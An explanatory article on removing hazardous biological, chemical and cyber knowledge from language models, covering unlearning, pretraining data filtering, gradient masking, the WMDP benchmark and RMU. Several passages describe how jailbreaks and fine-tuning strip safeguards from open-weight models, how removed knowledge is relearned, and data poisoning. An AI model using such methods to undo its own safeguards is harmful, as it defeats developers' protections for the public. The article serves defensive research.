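# How broadly to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models

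## Removing knowledge from a model, and the levels at which it can be done

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Some of that text is relevant to biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and developers worry that a model trained on it could help someone carry one out. Knowledge removal aims to produce a model that lacks this information but keeps the rest of its knowledge. Developers can try to do this before training, by withholding text, or afterwards, by altering the finished model. Either way, they have to decide whether to remove a whole subject such as biology, one field within it such as virology, or only a list of particular facts.

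### Why developers do not rely on refusals

The usual safeguards act on a model's behavior. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, and many add separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that these measures leave the underlying capability intact. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past the refusal (a "jailbreak") therefore obtains the information, but a jailbreak yields nothing useful if the model lacks that information. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, an early survey, drew a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences between answers. That technique adjusts how a model responds, whereas removal targets the knowledge behind the response.

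The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can switch off the external filters. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on text they choose, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once it is published. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

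Researchers have had little success building refusals and similar safeguards that survive fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid earlier attempts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats training data curation and tamper-resistant unlearning as work to be done. Removing knowledge isn't a permanent fix either. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so difficult.

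### The model that removal aims at

Two collections of text define a removal task. The forget set stands for what the model should no longer know, and the retain set for what it should still know. Either may consist of questions instead of running text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, give the standard formal version. The training corpus $D$ divides into a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. A training algorithm $A$ applied to the whole corpus gives the original model, $M = A(D)$. The ideal result of removal is

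$$M_r = A(D_r),$$

the model that the same training would have produced if the forget set had never existed.

Retraining a large model from scratch for every request costs too much, so most methods start from $M$ and adjust its weights $\theta$ to minimize a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(x;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

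The first term rewards the model for doing worse on the forget set. Its simplest form is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to predict the forget-set text. The second term is usually the normal training loss on the retain set. Without it, nothing in the objective would stop the damage from spreading to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

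A model can meet this objective and still differ from the ideal. Si and colleagues wanted an unlearned model's output to differ as much as possible from the original model's on the forget set ("effectiveness") and to stay close to it on the retain set ("locality"). A model that produced gibberish whenever biology came up would do very well by that standard. A model trained without biology texts would instead answer in fluent sentences and get many of them wrong. Researchers can seldom measure this gap, since they rarely have the full pretraining corpus and so cannot train $M_r$ for comparison. Xu and colleagues note that benchmarks instead use a small reference model trained on a small retain set.

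### Unlearning, filtering and localization

Unlearning changes an existing model. The developer gathers a forget set and a retain set, picks a loss for each, and trains for a short while. Some methods adjust the existing weights. Si and colleagues catalogued others that insert a small extra layer and train only that, or that find the individual neurons most associated with the unwanted information and set them to zero. Unlearning is appealing because it takes little training and because a developer needs only samples of the unwanted material, not every document that contained it. The main worry is relearning, in which removed knowledge returns when someone trains the model further.

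Pretraining data filtering removes chosen text before the model trains on it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on biological topics of concern, then searched every pretraining document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and were kept. A strict version of the filter discarded the rest, 8.42% of the collection. A milder version sent flagged documents in the last phase of training to a classifier, which restored those that merely shared vocabulary with the topics of concern. This cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on what was left. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but a developer who later changes what to remove has to train again. Filtering produces the ideal $M_r$ by construction, though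 only for the part of the forget set that the filter caught.

Knowledge localization lets the model learn the material but steers that knowledge into a part that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small share of the units in every layer for the target subject. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to that subject changes only the reserved units, because the method zeroes the gradients (the correction signals of training) for all the others. On text that the classifier confidently clears, the method switches the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Ambiguous text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Roland and colleagues extend the idea to several subjects, with a separate removable module each for virology, cybersecurity,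 nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. After one training run, the developer can serve the model with any combination of the modules.

### Domain, subfield and fact

All three techniques require someone to decide what belongs in the forget set. The options form a concept hierarchy, an ordering of knowledge from broad to narrow. Biology is a harmless example. At the level of the domain, the forget set covers every text about biology, and afterwards the model should fail on ecology, genetics and cells. At the level of the subfield, a developer might remove only cell biology. The model should still answer questions about genetics and ecology, which are sibling concepts of cell biology because they share the parent concept biology. At the level of the fact, the developer might remove only the statement that mitochondria supply most of a cell's energy,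 and the model should still be able to explain what a cell nucleus does.

A narrow removal leaves more material from which someone can reconstruct what is missing. If a model retains the facts that hard-working muscle cells use a lot of energy and contain many mitochondria, someone can infer the deleted fact in one step. This is one form of leakage, in which removed knowledge can still be reached through paraphrases, indirect questions or related concepts. A broad removal closes off those routes but causes collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that the developer meant to keep. Adjacent knowledge, which is harmless but close in subject to the target, as medicine is to biology, is most at risk.

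Even removing a whole domain requires deciding where that domain ends. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, they compared their method with two filters. The weak filter dropped only the articles that a classifier labeled as biology. The strict one also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both were meant to remove biology, but they reflected different assumptions about how much of it appears in articles on other subjects.

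Xu and colleagues offer the first explicit formal definitions of removal at different levels. They define domain-level forgetting with a function $\phi$ that assigns each piece of text to a domain. For a requested domain $q_{\text{dom}}$, the forget set is

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\, x \in D \mid \phi(x) = q_{\text{dom}} \,\}.$$

Instance-level forgetting targets a specific statement $q_{\text{inst}}$, and the forget set holds the training text that matches it:

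$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\, x \in D \mid x = q_{\text{inst}} \,\}.$$

The Harry Potter universe is an example of a domain, and the sentence "Ron is 16 years old" is an example of an instance. Each also has an ideal forget set, which contains the actual forget set plus every text outside the corpus that carries the same information, such as a paraphrase or a logical consequence. The ideal set matters because deleting one wording of a fact does little good if the model still answers a rephrased question.

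The two definitions differ in whether a developer can list what to remove. A request about facts is a list, and someone can check each item, however long the list is. A request about a domain gives only a name, so $\phi$ has to classify every text in the corpus, and no one has a complete list of the statements that make up biology to check those classifications against. Information also appears outside its obvious sources. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that a model could learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia pages and reviews, without any training on the books. They argue that unlearning was well defined, with exact solutions, when it meant erasing the influence of one data point, but they see no comparable definition of success when the target is a concept spread over an unknown number of documents.

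Listing the facts to remove only partly avoids this difficulty. Even a countable set of facts can be expressed in countless ways, so Xu and colleagues have the model itself generate variants of each statement for the forget set. Their scheme also has no separate level for subfields. The domain-level definition doesn't specify how broad $q_{\text{dom}}$ must be, so a request to remove cell biology is formally a domain-level request. In practice it is harder, because $\phi$ must separate cell biology from genetics, a related subfield that shares its textbooks and much of its vocabulary.

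### WMDP and its choice of level

Most experiments on removing hazardous knowledge report results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and successful removal should lower a model's score to about that level. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

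The benchmark measures dangerous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of questions about the most dangerous knowledge would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge by hazard and tested only the middle band. They left out the most dangerous knowledge, as well as the general knowledge that a model should keep (their example is a sentence about mitochondria). The questions cover expert-level material in between, which may be a precursor of the hazard (research that comes before it), a neighbor (a less sensitive question on the same topic) or a component (one of several parts that an attack needs). Li and colleagues are betting that a model without this related knowledge will also lack the most dangerous knowledge.

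Some direct evidence supports the bet. While assembling the biology questions, the team set aside 122 as too sensitive to publish and later used them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one model and one unlearning method. That method also lowered scores on ordinary virology, so the result cannot show that a more precise removal would carry over to the private questions.

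WMDP favors removal at roughly the level of the subfield, because its questions cover the expertise surrounding the most dangerous facts. A method that deleted only those facts would appear to fail. Removing the whole domain would also lower the WMDP score, but the damage would be visible on other tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge across academic subjects that researchers usually report alongside WMDP. Li and colleagues wrote questions mainly about offensive knowledge, so that unlearning would spare material such as biosafety protocols. They chose not to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the safety benefit outweighed the loss of general ability. They also supplied similar tests in economics, law and physics so that researchers could practice unlearning on harmless material.

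Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

### How RMU works

The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which other methods are now often compared against. During training, RMU acts on the model's hidden states rather than its answers. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes to the next layer.

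The procedure starts with two copies of the trained model. One stays frozen as a reference and the other receives the updates. The developer picks a fairly early layer $\ell$, the seventh in Zephyr-7B, and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays fixed from then on. For each token $t$ of a forget-set text with $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss measures how far the updated model's hidden state at layer $\ell$ lies from a scaled-up version of that direction:

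$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|_2^2\right]$$

Minimizing this loss pushes the hidden states for hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. The constant $c$ sets how far out that point lies, and it was 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the larger Yi-34B. The size of the push matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method steered hidden states toward those of a novice in the subject. The team found that this worked because it made the hidden states larger, which later layers have difficulty processing, and a random direction worked equally well.

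The retain loss has the same shape, with the frozen model as its target. For each token of a retain-set text with $L_r$ tokens, it penalizes any drift from the original hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \right\|_2^2\right]$$

Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ (1,200 for Zephyr-7B) is the weight on the retain loss. Training updates only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, and a few hundred batches of text are enough. To remove two subjects, the method alternates between updates on biosecurity text and updates on cybersecurity text.

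RMU does not train on the WMDP questions. Its forget set for biology is the research papers from which the experts wrote the questions, and its forget set for cybersecurity is passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. For the retain set, Li and colleagues had prepared texts on general biology and computing, but they got better results with ordinary Wikipedia articles, because retain texts too close to the target tended to restore the removed knowledge. The drawback is that nothing in the training data marks where hazardous biology ends and harmless biology begins.

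On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Three competing methods either left far more of the hazardous knowledge in place or damaged general ability much more. However, Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than erase it, because it alters just three layers, and in their own test, fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model.

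## The case for removing a whole domain

A developer who removes all of biology doesn't have to decide where harmless biology ends and hazardous biology begins, and a whole subject is easier to label than a hazard. Removing the subject also leaves fewer fragments from which someone could rebuild the hazardous knowledge, and most uses of a model don't require every subject. Few researchers openly recommend cutting that much, so the case for it comes partly from arguments about narrower models and partly from the design of experiments.

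### Drawing the boundary

Wikipedia's content classification service already sorts articles into 64 topics, including biology, so a developer can collect a forget set for the whole domain without hiring a biologist. Hazardous biology has no ready-made label, so Li and colleagues needed paid specialists to write questions about it, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter terms from more than 24,000 papers.

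A broad boundary also makes filtering mistakes less harmful. If a developer removes all of biology, a borderline text might be an article on farming or nutrition, whereas if the developer removes only the hazard itself, a borderline text may contain some of the dangerous material. This margin for error may matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training text. It found that the number of examples needed to change a model's behavior stays roughly constant as models get larger. If overlooked documents work the same way, a larger model trained on more text needs a filter that misses a smaller share of it.

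A narrow filter can leave much of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so about two-thirds of that advantage remained. The models kept their useful capabilities. The remaining harmful knowledge may have come from ordinary science still in the training text, as supporters of removing the whole domain would expect, or from harmful documents that the classifier missed.

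### Knowing only what the job requires

In the LessWrong post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (scasper, 2023) made an early version of the argument from need. He proposed that a model used where the stakes are high should know only what its application requires. His main reason was that developers can't anticipate every way a model might fail or be misused. Removing capabilities outside a model's purpose therefore avoids some dangers that a list of dangerous facts would miss because no one had thought of them.

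Casper called this "scoping" and described two ways to do it. Passive scoping works like a whitelist, with the model learning or keeping only what its task requires. Active scoping works like a blacklist and removes a named area. Removing biology is active scoping, but the whitelist reasoning supports it for any model whose job has nothing to do with biology, such as a coding assistant. Casper doubted that ordinary fine-tuning could do either, because it rewards and corrects only a model's outputs, and large pretrained models tend to retain what they have learned. He therefore wanted developers to curate the training data or change the model's internal mechanisms.

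Casper also worried that a model might learn to do harm from text that looks benign, which is a reason to remove more. But he thought a model trained on heavily curated text might be too weak for many of the uses people want. As an example, he wanted a model that could not help a bioterrorist but could still pass the AP Biology exam, which American high school students take for college credit. That goal rules out removing all of biology.

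In a comment on Casper's post, a user named aog noted that if hazardous knowledge came from identifiable documents, developers could leave those documents out. The harder problem is knowledge that a model assembles from many harmless sources, such as textbooks on biology and computer science. This is probably the best argument for a broad cut, since removing the pieces would mean removing the textbooks. But aog was more cautious, because nobody knew how much of this knowledge a developer could remove without harming ordinary capabilities. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that a narrower cut could still help, because a model that has to work out the missing knowledge might need to reason in writing, and a monitor could read that reasoning. This assumes that someone is monitoring the model, which nobody can guarantee once people have downloaded the weights.

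Gabe M suspected that the harmful part of a field like biotechnology is small and fairly self-contained. If so, removing the whole domain mostly discards harmless knowledge for no benefit. He conceded that this depends on how much general knowledge has both harmful and peaceful uses. To measure how separable knowledge is, Casper suggested taking $n$ textbooks and $n$ matching exams, unlearning one textbook at a time, and giving every resulting model all the exams. In the ideal $n \times n$ grid of scores, each model fails only the exam that matches the textbook it unlearned.

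Thomas Kwa pointed out that GPT-4's knowledge of coding does not reduce to a list of facts, although it still seems possible to remove. Developers can't list a skill item by item, which favors removing the whole domain. However, RogerDearnaley observed that vaccine research and weapons work use the same microbiology skills, so removing them would take away the model's ability to do either. He thought such work called for a model capable and well aligned enough to judge the ethics of what it was doing or, failing that, authorized, logged and monitored access to a simpler tool. Other researchers have since built detachable modules and movable experts that could support this kind of access control.

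MiguelDev objected to removal at any level. He argued that a model with no knowledge of harm can't recognize it or defend itself against people who want to exploit it. His argument is more convincing for behavior than for facts. A model needs some understanding of deception to notice that a user is lying, but it can't be tricked into revealing technical details it never learned. His evidence was also thin. He compared how well two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, repeated a shutdown instruction after fine-tuning.

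### Restricting a model without erasing anything

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests outside its job, which, like other refusal training, leaves the off-topic knowledge in the model. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call this "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. A model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, for example, should decline to write a recipe. When the permitted tasks were in math and programming, a model given only a written instruction refused 28% of off-topic requests from categories outside the training examples. Circuit Breakers, a method that pushes the model's hidden states for unwanted requests away from their usual direction, raised this to 96%.

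Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, where each user gets only the access that a task requires. They rewrite chosen weight matrices as a sum of simple components and let the operator decide how many to use:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Here $b_i$ and $a_i$ are vectors that together form one component, and $g$ is the level of access. Lowering $g$ shrinks the set of computations the model can perform on a request, and raising it to the maximum restores the full model. This method suits a company that runs the model on its own computers and wants different settings for different users. It offers no protection for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can set $g$ to its maximum.

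### Difficulties with building a narrow model

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, see similar safety benefits in narrow systems, which may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier for researchers to understand and verify. People might also find it easier to stay in control of narrow tools, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world. But the team found that networks sometimes need broad training to learn a narrow skill.

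Their test used strings of bits, each a one or a zero. In each of four simple tasks, a network had to determine whether a particular set of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A combined task asked the same about all sixteen bits:

$$y = \bigoplus_{i \in I_0 \cup I_1 \cup I_2 \cup I_3} x_i$$

Each $I_j$ is the set of four positions used in one simple task, and $\oplus$ is addition that keeps only whether the total is odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, most within 200 million examples. The networks probably solved the four simple tasks first and then combined the answers.

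Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. Their result is evidence mainly against strict whitelisting, which withholds everything except the target skill. But it also suggests that removing one domain could make another harder to learn. If medicine builds on biology as the combined task builds on the simple ones, a model trained without biology may learn medicine poorly even from the medical texts left in its training data.

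Cutting a domain such as biology out of a finished model has a different problem, which is that a developer can't expect to find the knowledge stored in one place. Michaud and colleagues tried to shrink a general language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into one specialized in Python programming. After some further training, deleting parts of the model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The researchers found no clear division between "Python" neurons and the rest.

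### How selective gradient masking isolates biology

Shilov and colleagues got around this by deciding in advance where biology would go. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. Their method, selective gradient masking, divides the weights into a removable part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and a permanent part, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. In each layer, the removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately. An article $x$ labeled as biology changes only the removable weights. With prediction loss $\ell$ and step size $\eta$, the update is, in simplified form,

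$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}}\,\ell(x;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

The team treated a random tenth of the other articles as free of biology. For these articles, they switched off the removable part and trained only the permanent weights. They left the remaining articles unlabeled, since some may contain biology, and trained all the weights on them. After training, they set the removable part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, to zero.

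Unlabeled articles can also teach a model some biology, since an article on medicine can explain a good deal about cells. Shilov and colleagues found that most of this knowledge still ends up in the removable part of the model. Once the model has learned biology there from the labeled articles, related text mainly strengthens the same weights.

They measured this effect in a separate experiment on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After removal, their 64-million-parameter model knew only as much Spanish as ordinary training would have taught it from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the hidden amount, whereas a model trained on filtered data learns from all the text the filter misses. That percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though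 even the largest is tiny by current standards.

### What the broader filter added

The Wikipedia experiment also compared the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, with the strict one, which also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data repeated the remaining text more often. Before testing, the team slightly adjusted each model's output probabilities so that a model would not appear ignorant of biology only because it gave biological words very low probabilities.

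Shilov and colleagues tested each model on articles that it had not seen and recorded its loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. To make the losses easier to interpret, they trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute $C$:

$$\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. For each filtered or masked model, the curve gives the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The "compute penalty" is the percentage by which this falls below the full training compute. A 95% penalty on biology means an unfiltered model could predict biology articles equally well with one-twentieth of the training compute.

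| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on adjacent subjects | Penalty on general subjects | Biology text needed to restore the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million tokens |

The adjacent subjects are the three that the strict filter removed, and the general subjects are culture, geography, and history and society. The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the freed training time went to those articles.

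Extending the filter to adjacent subjects raised the penalty on biology only from 95% to 96%, while the penalty on adjacent subjects rose from 7% to 67%. This counts against the argument that models learn much biology from fragments in other articles. The weak filter left in whatever biology the medical, chemical and environmental articles contained, so if those fragments taught the model much, removing them should have had a large effect. Removing them did have some effect, as the equivalent biology training fell from about 5% to 4% of the full amount. But for any given loss of adjacent knowledge, the weak filter removed more biology than the strict one.

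Even the weak filter, which kept every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, left the model slightly worse at predicting such articles than the unfiltered model. One would expect this if those subjects partly depend on biology.

Selective gradient masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to adjacent subjects, but with a 5% penalty on general knowledge. The team checked that the higher biology loss was spread across many words and did not come from a few extreme failures. They found a similar pattern when the subject to remove was military and warfare and the adjacent subjects were history, biography and transportation, so the pattern does not seem specific to biology.

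The broader filter barely improved durability either. To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 325 training steps with the weak filter and 350 with the strict filter, about 8% more. It took only 50 steps with RMU, which the team applied to the finished unfiltered model, so the technique mattered far more than the breadth of removal.

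Selective gradient masking also lasted 350 steps, but this may be partly because the masked model was slightly weaker. To check, the team stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. In that comparison, the masked model recovered biology in about as many steps as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at the start, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

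The 67% penalty on adjacent subjects might be acceptable for a coding assistant, since few of its users will ask about medicine. It would be a large loss for a general chatbot to accept in return for one percentage point of extra forgetting and seven million tokens of extra resistance.

### How far the Wikipedia result reaches

Both filters removed at least all of biology, and one also removed neighboring fields. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing only virology would have worked as well. Testing that requires filtering out a narrower target and keeping the fields around it, as in later work that filters out medical text but tries to keep biology.

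The models were also very small. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and they considered the models too weak to give meaningful scores on WMDP. They instead measured loss, averaged over every token in an article. A model with a high average loss might still answer particular questions correctly, and the hazard depends on those answers.

Biology was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 3.7% of the text, it was probably more common than hazardous material is in real training data. Larger models also learn more from each example, so they could learn far more than this one did from the few documents that escape a filter. The strict filter could therefore be more useful for larger models than it was here, but testing a single model size can't show whether it would be.

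Shilov and colleagues chose biology because it gave them a realistic test with labels already available, but they do not recommend removing it. They suggest that vetted users might keep access to the full model for work such as medical research. Anthropic, discussing the modular method that Roland and colleagues later developed, says that some capabilities with both harmful and peaceful uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. This concern also applies to filtering. If it is true of the knowledge that developers most want to remove, even removing a domain as broad as biology could leave some of that knowledge behind.

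## The case for removing a subfield and keeping its neighbors

In most published filtering experiments, researchers try to remove the part of a science that carries the risk and keep the science around it, so that the model can still teach biology or help with ordinary research. This approach removes less than a whole domain but more than a list of facts. Few of the researchers argue for it over the alternatives, but their tests show that they wanted to keep the neighboring knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues scored their filtered models on high-school and college biology, and Chen and colleagues checked that theirs could still answer harmless questions in chemistry and biology.

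At least one large company also filters at this level. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge." Outsiders know little else about the filtering, and Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive." Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI researchers found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell whether a disappointing result comes from filtering at the subfield level or from a weak filter.

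### Why a subfield might be separable

Filtering out a subfield can work only if a model learns that subfield mainly from texts about it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of scientific and engineering knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, whereas a model can pick up general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from almost any text. This difference would explain why filtering out toxic text has worked poorly. The team tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it produced harmful answers more readily when a prompt contained examples of them.

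Casper and colleagues read the wider literature similarly. They report that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering has produced durable safeguards, but filtering out "more niche science topics" has not. They count *Deep Ignorance* among the successes, although it targeted only hazardous biology. If they are right, a subfield may be close to the narrowest topic that filtering can durably remove.

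### Medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology

In the most detailed test of this level, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that lacked medical knowledge but retained knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials, even the largest model trained on ordinary web text did poorly on medical questions, which left little knowledge for a filter to remove.

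Before filtering, they defined medicine by working backwards from the topics in three medical tests, concentrating on information that could be useful in a clinic. Their definition covers symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, medical devices, the drug industry, human physiology, neurology and medical genetics. It also covers virology, immunology and the study of disease. It excludes psychiatry and psychology, public health and epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare, health policy, and biochemistry or genetics unrelated to medicine.

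Many universities would draw the line elsewhere, since they teach virology to biologists and psychiatry to doctors. The choice affects what the results mean, because the biology these models kept did not include viruses, immunity or human physiology. A developer who wanted to remove only virology would have to draw a finer line that kept immunology.

To label individual words, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one recognizable theme. They had a language model describe the features of an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and kept 600 with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). They then spread the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one medical feature,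 so it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter."

Labeling all the training text this way would have cost too much. The two researchers labeled a sample of 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from it to train a much smaller classifier, which labeled the rest. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to virology or computer security.

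### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Documents rarely cover only one subject. One page in the sample praised a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentioned food poisoning in only one sentence, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Only about 23% of the documents in the training text contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford built for comparison flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Discarding them removes a lot of harmless text, including some biology, and leaves in the medical sentences scattered through other documents.

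Token filtering keeps the page and skips the medical words. In its first version, loss masking, the model reads every token but learns to predict only the harmless ones. If $m_t$ is 1 for a token that the classifier labels medical and 0 otherwise, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. The drawback is that the model still sees the medical words as context and may form some understanding of them. The second version, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The model then never sees the word, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

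Rathi and Radford compared the approaches on models with 521 million parameters, using filters that discarded between 3% and 50% of tokens. For any given loss on medical papers, token filtering led to a lower loss on biology papers. In other words, it reached the same recall (the share of medical text that a filter catches) with better precision (the share of discarded text that is medical).

### How much medicine the models lost

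Like Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict the text as well as the filtered model. They divided the filtered model's training compute by that amount and reported the result as a slowdown. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. A 30-fold slowdown equals a compute penalty of about 97%, close to the 95% for the weak biology filter.

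Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) identifies this result as the most relevant earlier evidence on how filtering scales. The result counts against the worry that larger models will overcome filtering by learning more from the text a filter misses. However, the largest of these models is still small, and Rathi and Radford allow that the trend could reverse if a far more capable model can learn a subject from the few examples the filter missed.

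The 7,000-fold figure is also rough. Each model trained on the amount of text that makes best use of its training compute, and under that rule compute grows with about the square of model size. The smallest unfiltered model would then have used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range, so the figure probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the trained models.

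Loss on medical text also favors loss masking, which acts directly on that loss, so the two researchers gave their largest models exam questions as well. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the licensing questions and the medical part of MMLU. It also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or non-science subjects.

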